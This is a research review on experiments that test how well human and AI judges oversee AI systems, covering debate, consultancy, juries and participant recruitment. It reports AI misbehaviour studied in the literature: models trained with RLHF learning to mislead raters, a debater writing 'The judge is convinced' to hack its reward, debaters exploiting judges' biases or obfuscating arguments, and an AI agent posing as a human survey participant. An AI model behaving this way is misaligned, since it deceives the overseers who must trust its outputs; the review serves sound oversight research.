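Studies usually measure accuracy, the share of final verdicts that are right. When the AI is usually right, judges who approve everything score well even though they catch no errors. Developers have particular reason to worry about these judges because, as Elasky and colleagues argue, approving a bad answer in training teaches the model that bad reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

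So the experimenter should also report accuracy separately for the cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. In the study by Jain and colleagues, quotations and search results raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the assistant's verdict was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with them and 61.5% without, a difference too small to treat as an effect. Showing people the assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped more than quotations and search results did where the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate where it was wrong.

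Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The *Brier score* combines calibration with accuracy. For a question with two possible answers, one version is:

Brier score = (probability given to the right answer − 1)² + (probability given to the wrong answer − 0)²

Lower is better. A judge who is 80% sure and right scores 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and one who is 80% sure and wrong scores 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. Saying 50/50 always scores 0.5. Suppose two judges each get three questions out of four right. The one who was 75% sure every time averages 0.375. The one who was 99% sure every time averages 0.49, hardly better than refusing to choose. (Some papers use only one of the two terms, which halves every score, so a reader should check before comparing studies.)

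### A worked example

The first study by Recchia and colleagues involves nearly all of these choices. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four questions with two answer choices, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They picked the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants knew only that the AI was usually, but not always, right.

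For each question, participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then chatted freely with the model, without using the web, and gave a final probability. The experiment varied two things independently (a 2×2 design). Half the participants also saw the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. Half knew about a possible £6 bonus, which depended on whether an AI that imitated their way of questioning became more accurate. The bonus made no detectable difference, though such an indirect reward may not be a good test of incentives.

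Participants' first answers were right 55% of the time, close to chance, and their final answers were right 71% of the time. This was a large improvement, but still statistically significantly worse than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. People who saw no arguments ended at 69%, and those who saw arguments for both answers ended at 73%. The planned test found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved.

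One result was promising. When the model's direct answer was wrong, people who had seen both arguments were right more often than people who had not. But Recchia and colleagues hadn't preregistered this comparison, and a related test they had preregistered found no effect, so the result needs to be replicated.

The group that didn't see the arguments had a better (lower) Brier score, 0.329 compared with 0.376 for the group that did. These scores apparently use the two-term version of the formula. If so, a participant who always put 75% on the model's direct answer would have scored 0.375, about the same as the people who read both arguments. Recchia and colleagues think the group without arguments did better because it trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. The order could reverse with a less accurate model.

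The transcripts show a problem with the split between right and wrong answers. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model had supported the right answer during the chat, so there was no error to catch. In 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. An experimenter should therefore record what the AI tells each participant rather than rely only on the answer it gave beforehand. The paper also gives GPT-4's accuracy as the reason for choosing the questions but names GPT-3.5 as the model in the chat, and this inconsistency makes the comparison with 75% slightly less reliable.

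### Letting people look things up

Participants in that study had about seven minutes per question and nothing to check the model's answers against. In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning (again right 75% of the time), and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model.

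The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions would be useful to a non-expert, so this was a weak test of AI guidance in general.

More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This still happened in a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, in which participants expected the AI to be right and took support for any of its claims as support for its conclusion.

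That is plausible, but the study can't establish it. The model may have been wrong on exactly the questions where online material is misleading, in which case people who never saw its answer would have moved toward the same wrong answers. A comparison group that researched the same questions without the AI's answer could settle this. The study had such a group, but it was added later, wasn't randomly assigned, and had only ten people. They averaged 73%, no worse than the people with AI help, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study.

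### A second look at Bowman

People with a model beat the model in 2022 but not in 2025. Looking for a reason, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's data and found that longer conversations went with worse results on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. A replication dataset showed the same pattern, but the story questions did not.

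They suggest that participants often answered when they knew the answer and otherwise believed the model. A rough calculation shows that this could produce about the score they got. Someone who knows the answer to 43% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest scores about 57% alone, as Bowman's participants did. If they instead accept the model's answers to the other 57% of questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those (its overall score when asked directly), they score 43% + 33% = 76%, close to the 75.4% that participants scored with the model.

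The close match is partly luck, since models tend to do worse on questions that people also find hard. Longer conversations may also be a sign of harder questions rather than a cause of mistakes. But the calculation shows that people could have produced Bowman's result without evaluating any arguments, just by knowing some things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. Recchia and colleagues had largely removed it by choosing questions on which people started near chance.

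## What misleads human judges, and which protocols help them

If judges know things that the AI doesn't, as Recchia and colleagues suspect of Bowman's participants, a good score is weak evidence about the protocol. Several debate experiments avoided this problem by giving the debaters a text that the judge couldn't fully read, but still led to opposite conclusions.

### Debates about a hidden text

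The early experiments used questions from QuALITY, a collection of long stories that Bowman's team also used. Parrish and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a story to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, then showed both to people who hadn't read the whole story. The arguments didn't make these judges more accurate. Adding a round of counter-arguments made no difference either, as the team reported in its second paper, *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*.

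*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after consultancy. The debaters were also people who had read the story, but the judge could question them over several rounds, and software checked their quotations against the text.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each turn, and the judge saw the most persuasive one. Human judges answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no arguments. The human judges were also more accurate than AI judges under every protocol.

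The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the judges received different amounts of information. One or two short arguments contain few facts, and Parrish's judges couldn't request more. In a longer exchange with checked quotations, the debaters bring up the relevant passages, and a dishonest debater can't invent any. But the teams also used different debaters and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

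### Judges who already have an opinion

People have opinions about vaccines, but not about a story they haven't read. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues screened 650 candidates and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources debated each claim for three rounds, and the judge could question either one.

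Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at 60.0%. The sessions in which the consultant contradicted the judge help explain the gap. Consultants who were right persuaded 75% of mistaken judges to switch to the right answer, but consultants who were wrong persuaded 51% of correct judges to switch to the wrong one. A single adviser could therefore change many judges' answers, and being right made it only moderately more persuasive.

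Across all consultancy sessions, judges reached the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, a more accurate consultant, right 70% of the time, would have made judges as accurate as they were with debate. Debate's 10-point lead therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges but by only 4.7 among sceptics, and chance could easily explain the smaller difference (p = 0.2). These results don't establish that debate works better on people who accept mainstream science. When Rahman and colleagues tested whether the two groups differed, they got an odds ratio of 1.55 with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74, which includes 1, the value that would mean no difference.

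Consultancy also left judges badly overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.335, compared with 0.231 after debate. These must be one-term scores, because judges who are right 70% of the time could hardly get a two-term score of 0.231. A judge who always says 50/50 gets a one-term score of 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues studied topics on which people have weaker opinions, such as whether anyone has built an exascale computer. They analysed responses from 507 people across five experiments, and each person read only one debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, as 19 of the 92 judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 of the 80 judges switched to the right statement and 18 switched to the wrong one.

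The change within the debate group was statistically significant (p = .028) and the change within the consultancy group was not, but this doesn't establish that the two protocols differ. The paper doesn't test this directly for human judges, but the published counts make a test possible. Final judgments were correct in 53 of 92 cases for debate and 39 of 80 for consultancy, which gives p ≈ .25. Comparing how much each group improved gives a p-value slightly under .05, before any correction for the number of comparisons in the study. This second test is also biased towards debate, because the debate group started below chance.

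The starting accuracy depended partly on the researchers' decision to balance the groups by what people believed about the general topic, which they did by randomly dropping some members of any over-represented side. With debate, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among judges who held the true belief, and from 20% to 44%, still below chance, among those who held the false one. If 90% of a population held the true belief, the same results would give a final accuracy of about 68%, so the 57.6% is not an estimate of how well the public would judge such debates.

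Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. One of their true statements is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which a well-informed judge could reasonably dispute.

| Study | Debaters | What the debaters had that judges lacked | Right after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People | The full story | No gain | No arguments |
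| Michael and colleagues | People | The full story | 84% | 74%, consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | The full story | 88% | 60%, no arguments |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reference sources | 70.1% | 60.0%, consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Wider knowledge | 57.6% | 48.8%, consultancy |

In the three studies with a consultancy figure in the table, debate beats consultancy by 9 or 10 points, a surprisingly consistent lead for such different tasks. Final accuracy varies much more. It is high where the debaters could quote a text that settled the question, and modest where the judge had to decide which of two confident accounts to believe. Most work people will want AI to do is probably closer to the second case.

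### AI judges in the same debates

Khan's, Rahman's and Carro's teams also gave their debates to AI judges. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o role-play each of their human judges, using that person's age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. These persona-based judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

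The paper suggests that such judges could help supervise advanced models, but they may not have judged as the people did. In debates, persona-based judges gave the same verdict as the corresponding human 66% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o without a persona (68%). Two judges who were right 78% and 70% of the time, and whose mistakes were independent, would agree about 61% of the time. The personas seem to have improved accuracy for some reason other than imitating the person.

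The improvement may not carry over to other settings. When Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic, most finished close to human accuracy. Without such instructions, debate raised some models' accuracy and lowered others'. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (a drop that just missed statistical significance), and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Some small models were very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second.

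The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accurately describes who improved, but could mislead readers about who judged better. Without induced beliefs, the five commercial models finished between 79% and 96%, compared with 57.6% for people. The models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had little to add. Debate did help the AI judges in Khan's experiment, who couldn't have known what was in the story. On this basis, Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief.

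### How a debater can win with the wrong answer

Debate is supposed to work because a lie is harder to defend than the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the style of an argument can outweigh that advantage. Two AI debaters argued over who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to fix the judge's attention on an early point, reason fallaciously, use professional jargon, or be longer. They did this to the truthful side as often as to the other, to separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

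Each of the 369 participants judged one dialogue. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to turn an even split into a win rate of about 59%. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own, so the study doesn't show which of them works.

The 8.6-point figure depends partly on how Liu and colleagues chose the dialogues. Before recruiting anyone, they had six AI models judge each dialogue. They kept a rewritten dialogue only if it moved at least one model towards the rewritten side and moved none away, and otherwise generated it again. Ordinary, unfiltered padding or jargon would probably have had less effect. But training a debater to win against an AI judge applies the same kind of filter many thousands of times, so the figure could easily be too low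 for such a debater.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. However, there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two. The results would look the same if the two stories where it spoke first were easier. Telling these explanations apart would require running every story in both orders.

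Noticing the trick may offer some protection. The 88 people who correctly named the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they named it after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected an argument is more likely to call it biased. Similarly, judges who cited physical evidence in their explanations were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others, but some stories may just have had more telling evidence. A follow-up could give a random half of the judges a checklist for noting what physical evidence supports each accusation.

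Training on human ratings can produce such tricks without anyone instructing the model to use them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check a model's answers. RLHF made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on QuALITY questions and by 18% on programming problems. People with more time or a critic's help might do better.

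AI judges also tend to err by approving too much. In 14 of Elasky and colleagues' 20 experimental conditions, at least 70% of the judges' mistakes were acceptances of a wrong answer. An opponent in the debate can reduce this problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models to convince an AI judge, and a model that argued alone learned to write things like "The judge is convinced" into its answer. When a deliberately weakened judge saw an answer, an opponent's reply and a rebuttal, training gave nearly the same accuracy as it had with the normal judge and no rebuttal. An extra turn may not help people as much, since they get tired of reading.

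### Arguments too long to check

A debater can also mislead a judge without any rhetoric. According to UK AISI, dishonest debaters in OpenAI's early human trials won by being ambiguous and by obfuscating. The team handled much of the ambiguity by changing the rules. Obfuscation was harder to handle, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

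Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 100-step calculation showing that a bridge will hold. The calculation contains a mistake, but each step looks fine and neither debater knows where the mistake is. The honest debater has good reason to think that the bridge will fall. If the rules let the honest debater challenge one step, the chance of picking the faulty one is 1 in 100.

If the judge distrusted every long argument that nobody had checked completely, the honest side could never win with one either, and some true claims have no short arguments. Training or a checklist might reduce the problems in Liu's study, but better judges wouldn't solve this one, because the judge isn't making a mistake about any particular step.

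Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, changed the second debater's task. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each of these is to be true, without having to find the false one. In the bridge example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole calculation then has only a 37% chance of being right (0.99^100).

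A sound calculation whose steps each looked 99% certain would get the same 37%. The protocol's guarantee therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't change when these probabilities change slightly. It is unclear how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments.

### Several judges instead of one

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) use the term *judge hacking* for when a debater exploits the judge's systematic errors. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* argues on theoretical grounds that replacing a single judge with a diverse jury could reduce this risk.

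The theory starts from the Condorcet jury theorem. If three judges are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that all three judges are right, and the second covers the three ways exactly two can be right. For p = 0.6, the sum is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so the jury is right about 5 percentage points more often than one judge. For p = 0.4, the sum is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so the jury is right about 5 points less often.

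Shared bias breaks the assumption of independence. If all three judges make exactly the same mistakes, the jury is right 60% of the time, like each of its members. In a more realistic case, the jury can do worse than a single judge. Suppose each judge gets 90% right on the half of the questions that are straightforward, and 30% right on the other half, which contain a trap. Each judge still averages 60%, but a jury of three is right on 97.2% of the straightforward questions and 21.6% of the others, which averages 59.4%. As the jury grows, its accuracy falls towards 50%, because it gets nearly every straightforward question right and nearly every trap question wrong. A debater who could steer the discussion towards the traps would do so, and a large jury would then almost always be wrong.

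An experimenter who plans to use juries should therefore find out how often judges make the same mistakes, and on which questions. Average accuracy doesn't measure this.

Carro and colleagues tested voting with simulated juries. They took people who had read the same debate in different experiments, put them into 72 groups of three on paper, and counted the votes. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

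The paper reports these as the largest gains of any protocol with several judges, but most of the gain comes from the debate. Individuals in the pool from which the team formed the groups were right about 48% of the time before the debate and 59% after it. Voting lowered the first figure, as the theorem predicts for judges who are below 50%, and raised the second, which made the improvement look bigger. After the debate, the groups did only about 4 points better than those individuals. Three independent judges who were each right 58.6% of the time would reach 62.8% by voting, almost exactly the observed result, though the match is approximate because not everyone ended up in a group. Confidence weighting then added 2.8 points, or two more correct groups out of 72.

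Weighting votes by confidence can only work if confident people are right more often. Here, judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. But AI judges instructed to hold a false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. People who share a strong misconception might behave the same way, and weighting their votes by confidence would then make the jury worse.

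Discussion improved accuracy less than voting did. In the human groups, two to four judges talked for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another experiment, one person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. That person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance, and confidence rose again. The paper cites earlier research in which even a minute of small-group discussion improved people's estimates. Discussion may work better for estimating a quantity, where people can combine partial knowledge, than for choosing between two statements.

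With AI judges, the researchers could assign beliefs and observe the majority's influence. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were outvoted after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time during discussion, against 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, outvoted judges changed their answers 54% of the time, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. But those judges also had different demographic personas, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably change final accuracy under any of the protocols.

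For a team with a limited budget, these results favour three judges who vote separately over a panel that has to agree. They don't show that a jury would resist a debater trained to exploit it, because Carro's debaters argued for fixed statements and knew nothing about what the judges believed.

### Allowing for mistakes that nobody can locate

Juries are meant to make human errors less common. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) asks whether a debate can reach the right verdict despite the errors that remain. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, say 1%, and that nobody knows which ones.

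In his protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Both are AI systems. Bob gets an unusual power:

1. He picks a set of questions, making up at most 1% of all questions.
2. Whenever the debate depends on a human answer to one of these questions, Bob may replace that answer with whatever he likes.
3. Alice wins only if her argument survives.

Suppose Alice claims that a bridge is safe and her case rests entirely on one kind of human judgement, such as whether a weld looks sound. Bob puts questions about such welds in his set and wins. If she also has load tests and a separate calculation, he may not be able to cover all three kinds of evidence within 1%. Since Bob can choose the most damaging 1%, an argument that beats him would also survive any real errors of that size. Irving shows that, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when there is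 an argument that survives any errors of that size. He is less sure what happens when the debaters' ability is limited.

One difficulty is that the 1% could be a percentage of the questions people normally face or of those that come up once debaters have learned to play well. These could be very different, since debaters may steer towards questions that people get wrong. An experimenter can find out what trained debaters ask about by reading their debates, but perhaps nobody knows the full range of ordinary questions.

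It is also hard to write down a set that could contain billions of questions. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever a question comes up, Cliff judges whether it belongs to the set and is then reset so that earlier questions can't influence later answers. A random sample of questions shows whether Cliff is staying within the 1%. But Cliff has to anticipate a great deal, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

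In the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai worried that the protocol may be too strict. He imagined a debate about one particular computer program, with judges who could always say correctly whether a program would eventually stop. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny share of the answers about all programs, so Bob could overrule all the relevant ones. Alice would lose even though she was right and the judges had made no mistakes.

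Dai also asked how to measure ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that a team could sometimes get more accurate answers with more resources, for example by giving a group of specialists extra time, and could then compare ordinary judges with them. This works only if the team knows which range of questions to sample from, and it misses any errors the specialists share with the judges. Irving also suggested raising ε until the protocol stopped producing useful work and then lowering it a little. He admitted this wasn't a great option, since it sets the tolerance for human error by what is practical, and the real error rate could be higher.

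## Choosing between crowdworkers, trained judges and experts

Irving's error rate depends on whose errors a team measures. A team that measures it on crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through an online platform, learns little about a panel of surgeons. The choice of participants should therefore depend on the claim the study has to support.

If the claim is that the public often believes an AI's false medical advice, the team needs untrained participants who resemble the public in age, education and anything else that affects the result. If the claim is about the raters who train models, the best participants are those raters, or people whom the team hires, instructs and pays in the same way. If it is about the best supervision anyone could get, the team should recruit experts or train judges, and drop those who do badly. A protocol might work with such a panel even if it fails with untrained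 crowdworkers or with the people a developer employs.

| | Crowdworkers | Trained judges | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | Moderate, plus screening and training | High |
| Speed | Hours or days | Weeks | Weeks or months |
| Attention | Uneven, needs checking | Easier to follow over several sessions | Usually good, but time is short |
| Knowledge | General | The protocol | The subject |
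| Diversity | Wide, but not representative | Narrower after selection | Narrow |
| Availability | Tens of thousands | However many pass the screening | Often a few dozen |

Crowdworkers' pay varies a lot. Liu and colleagues paid $18 an hour. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026), an experiment on competition, paid a fixed £2.10 for a median of 17 minutes, or about £7.40 an hour before any bonus.

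Researchers can recruit crowdworkers very quickly. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, recruited 2,500 workers from the platform Prolific in one day. They set no quotas, and 71% of the sample came from Britain, although Prolific had nearly twice as many active workers in the United States (about 102,000) as in Britain (53,500). A team that wants to describe a national population has to set quotas, and will still reach only people who take surveys for money.

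Trained judges each give far more time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 judges completed 896 usable sessions of about 11 minutes, or roughly two and a half hours per person.

### Different judges, same material

Experts and laypeople can reach opposite verdicts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts. When the AI models had only been prompted, without further training on an author's books, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers leaned towards the AI writing, choosing it in 50–62% of quality comparisons.

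The trained readers also agreed with each other more about writing quality. Their κ was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Recruiting more general readers would give a more precise estimate of general taste, but that estimate wouldn't converge on the trained readers' verdict. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used both kinds of judge because expert writers aren't typical of the people who buy books.

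Crowdworkers judged empathy less reliably than both experts and AI models did. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had all three groups rate the same 200 conversations. Median agreement was 0.58 between two experts and 0.60 between an expert and a model. The supportive replies came from people, so the study tests how well the judges rate empathy, not how empathetic an AI is.

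*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 Prolific workers rate 900 real replies by AI assistants. An individual worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while the AI judge's agreement with the workers' average was 0.58. When the researchers reviewed cases where the AI judge and the workers disagreed, they mostly sided with the AI judge, but this is weak support for it because they had also written its instructions.

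An AI judge can't simply replace the experts, though. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a leading model agreed with the experts' consensus much less before the researchers calibrated it to the experts' reasoning than it did afterwards, and rewriting its prompt didn't close the gap.

### Too much knowledge, or too little

The best-known measurement of what expertise adds is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%. Leading AI models have since scored higher than both groups.

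GPQA's non-experts are close to the ideal judges for a study of supervision, because they can follow a technical argument without knowing the answer. Experts in the subject can make a protocol look useless because they already know many of the answers. Suppose a protocol raises accuracy from 50% to 70% on questions that the judge can't answer alone. Judges who already know the answers to 80% of the questions will only go from 90% to 94% overall, and the study may well miss an effect that small.

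Judges who know too little can spoil a study just as badly. If a debate depends on whether a proof assumes its own conclusion, a judge who can't read proofs can assess only the debaters' style. When such judges do no better than chance, the team can't tell whether the protocol is bad or the judges couldn't have used any protocol. To help check this, the team can run a pilot in which the judges see a few exchanges that a specialist would find one-sided. If they can't pick the winner even in those, the team needs other judges or easier material.

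### When the experts disagree

Experts often disagree about the right answers. Even after allowing for mistakes they recognised afterwards, GPQA's experts matched the official answer only 74% of the time. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small study, two experts' ratings of the same AI-written analysis differed by 0.67 points on average, while the two versions of the AI they were comparing differed by only 0.39. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI specialists rated how far AI could automate various tasks. Their agreement was 0.54, even with extra reviews to bring widely differing ratings closer together.

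Errors in the answer key distort the results in a predictable way. Suppose the key is wrong on a share e of two-option questions, the judge is really right with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the experts mislabel 10% of the questions, a perfect judge scores 90%, and every measured difference in accuracy between protocols shrinks by a fifth. If the judges make the same mistakes as the experts, their measured accuracy will be too high instead.

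Some disagreement comes from the wording of the question, and rewording can help. In Kumar and colleagues' study, experts agreed well on how much practical advice a reply gave (0.77) and poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). But some disagreement is about the subject itself, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats it as something to study rather than noise to remove.

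A team can drop questions its experts disagree on, but these are often the hard ones people want better supervision for. It is usually better to report results on these questions separately, and to compare how much the judges agree with the experts to how much the experts agree with each other.

### Screening and paying participants

Most screening happens before the main task. Comprehension questions identify people who haven't understood what they are judging, and the rest learn from a practice round with feedback. The software can keep each argument on the screen for a minimum time so that nobody clicks through without reading. Liu and colleagues used steps like these, plus two checks after the task, and excluded 31 of 400 people.

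Exclusions after the main task can bias a comparison. If padded arguments make people skim, a rule against fast reading removes the people the padding affected most. The team should fix its exclusion rules in advance and report how many people it excluded from each group. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) removed 35 workers from its second study, a reassuringly even 7 to 11 from each of the four groups.

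Selecting people by their beliefs is slower but not very expensive. At $18 an hour, a three-minute survey of the 650 candidates that Rahman's team screened would cost $585, or about $8.60 per judge kept. The survey should include unrelated questions so that candidates can't tell which answers will get them selected.

Many teams also require a high approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that researchers have accepted. This probably does little, because in Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers accepted 99.7% of ordinary submissions. Requiring a perfect record mainly excludes experienced workers. At that rate, if rejections were random, a worker with 1,000 submissions would have about a 5% chance of having none rejected.

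A bonus for correct answers encourages people to think, but also to look the answer up or ask a chatbot.

### Judges who ask a chatbot

When participants copy a chatbot's verdicts, the study measures the chatbot's judgement instead of theirs. This is especially harmful in the unaided group. Suppose unaided judges would be right 55% of the time and the chatbot is right 85% of the time. If 10% of the unaided group copy it, the group scores 58%. A protocol that adds 10 points then appears to add only 7, assuming nobody in the group using the protocol cheats.

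How often crowdworkers use language models to do their work depends heavily on the task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of the workers they recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk used one to summarise a scientific abstract. Mechanical Turk, once a standard source of participants, closed on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

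Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, then tried the task on Prolific and estimated that about a third of workers used AI. In a second experiment, they asked some workers directly not to use AI and showed them the text as an image so that they couldn't copy it. Estimated use fell from 28% to 16%. Asking people afterwards was unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 workers whose speed or pasted text revealed AI use admitted it. The direct request also lowered the quality of the summaries, as even those that seemed human-written kept less of the essential information.

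Summarising is close to the worst case for crowdworkers using AI, since it is tedious for people and easy for AI. Sehgal and colleagues matched 408 workers' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records and found help from ChatGPT in 1% of 712,930 submissions. 21 workers accounted for 64% of those. The 1% may be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, or too low, because most also used other chatbots that the researchers couldn't see.

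The 1% figure may be too low for a debate study, because AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and most debate experiments are both. Researchers still paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 with a payment decision where the instructions clearly prohibited AI. Prolific's optional detector covers only open-ended answers, so it wouldn't check a judge's verdict or confidence rating.

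Blocking pasting makes it harder for participants to submit LLM-written answers, but it also removes one of the best clues that they are trying to. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. One answer contained the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Researchers can get some of both benefits by recording copying and pasting in a pilot, then blocking them in the main study.

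Rilla and colleagues also warn that drawing attention to AI can make participants suspicious. In an alignment study, a stern warning about chatbots might change how people judge the AI's arguments, so every group should see the same warning. With a small panel, the surest safeguard against chatbot use is to watch people work on a video call.

### Participants who are AI

An AI agent can also complete a whole study on its own. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that answered as a person of a given age, education, income and party. It typed one key at a time, with typos, and kept its answers consistent with earlier ones. It failed only 10 of 6,000 attention checks. Some questions were designed to catch AIs by asking for something only an AI could easily do, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, and the agent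 nearly always declined. It could also infer what an experiment was testing and give answers that confirmed the hypothesis.

So passing an attention check no longer shows that a participant is human. This doesn't mean that such agents are common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that finishing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that checks identity, devices and behaviour over time. (One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.)

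The best evidence comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some were useless because more than 16% of real people failed them. Five worked well, including one for unnatural typing and two that hid instructions in transparent text, which agents read but people can't see.

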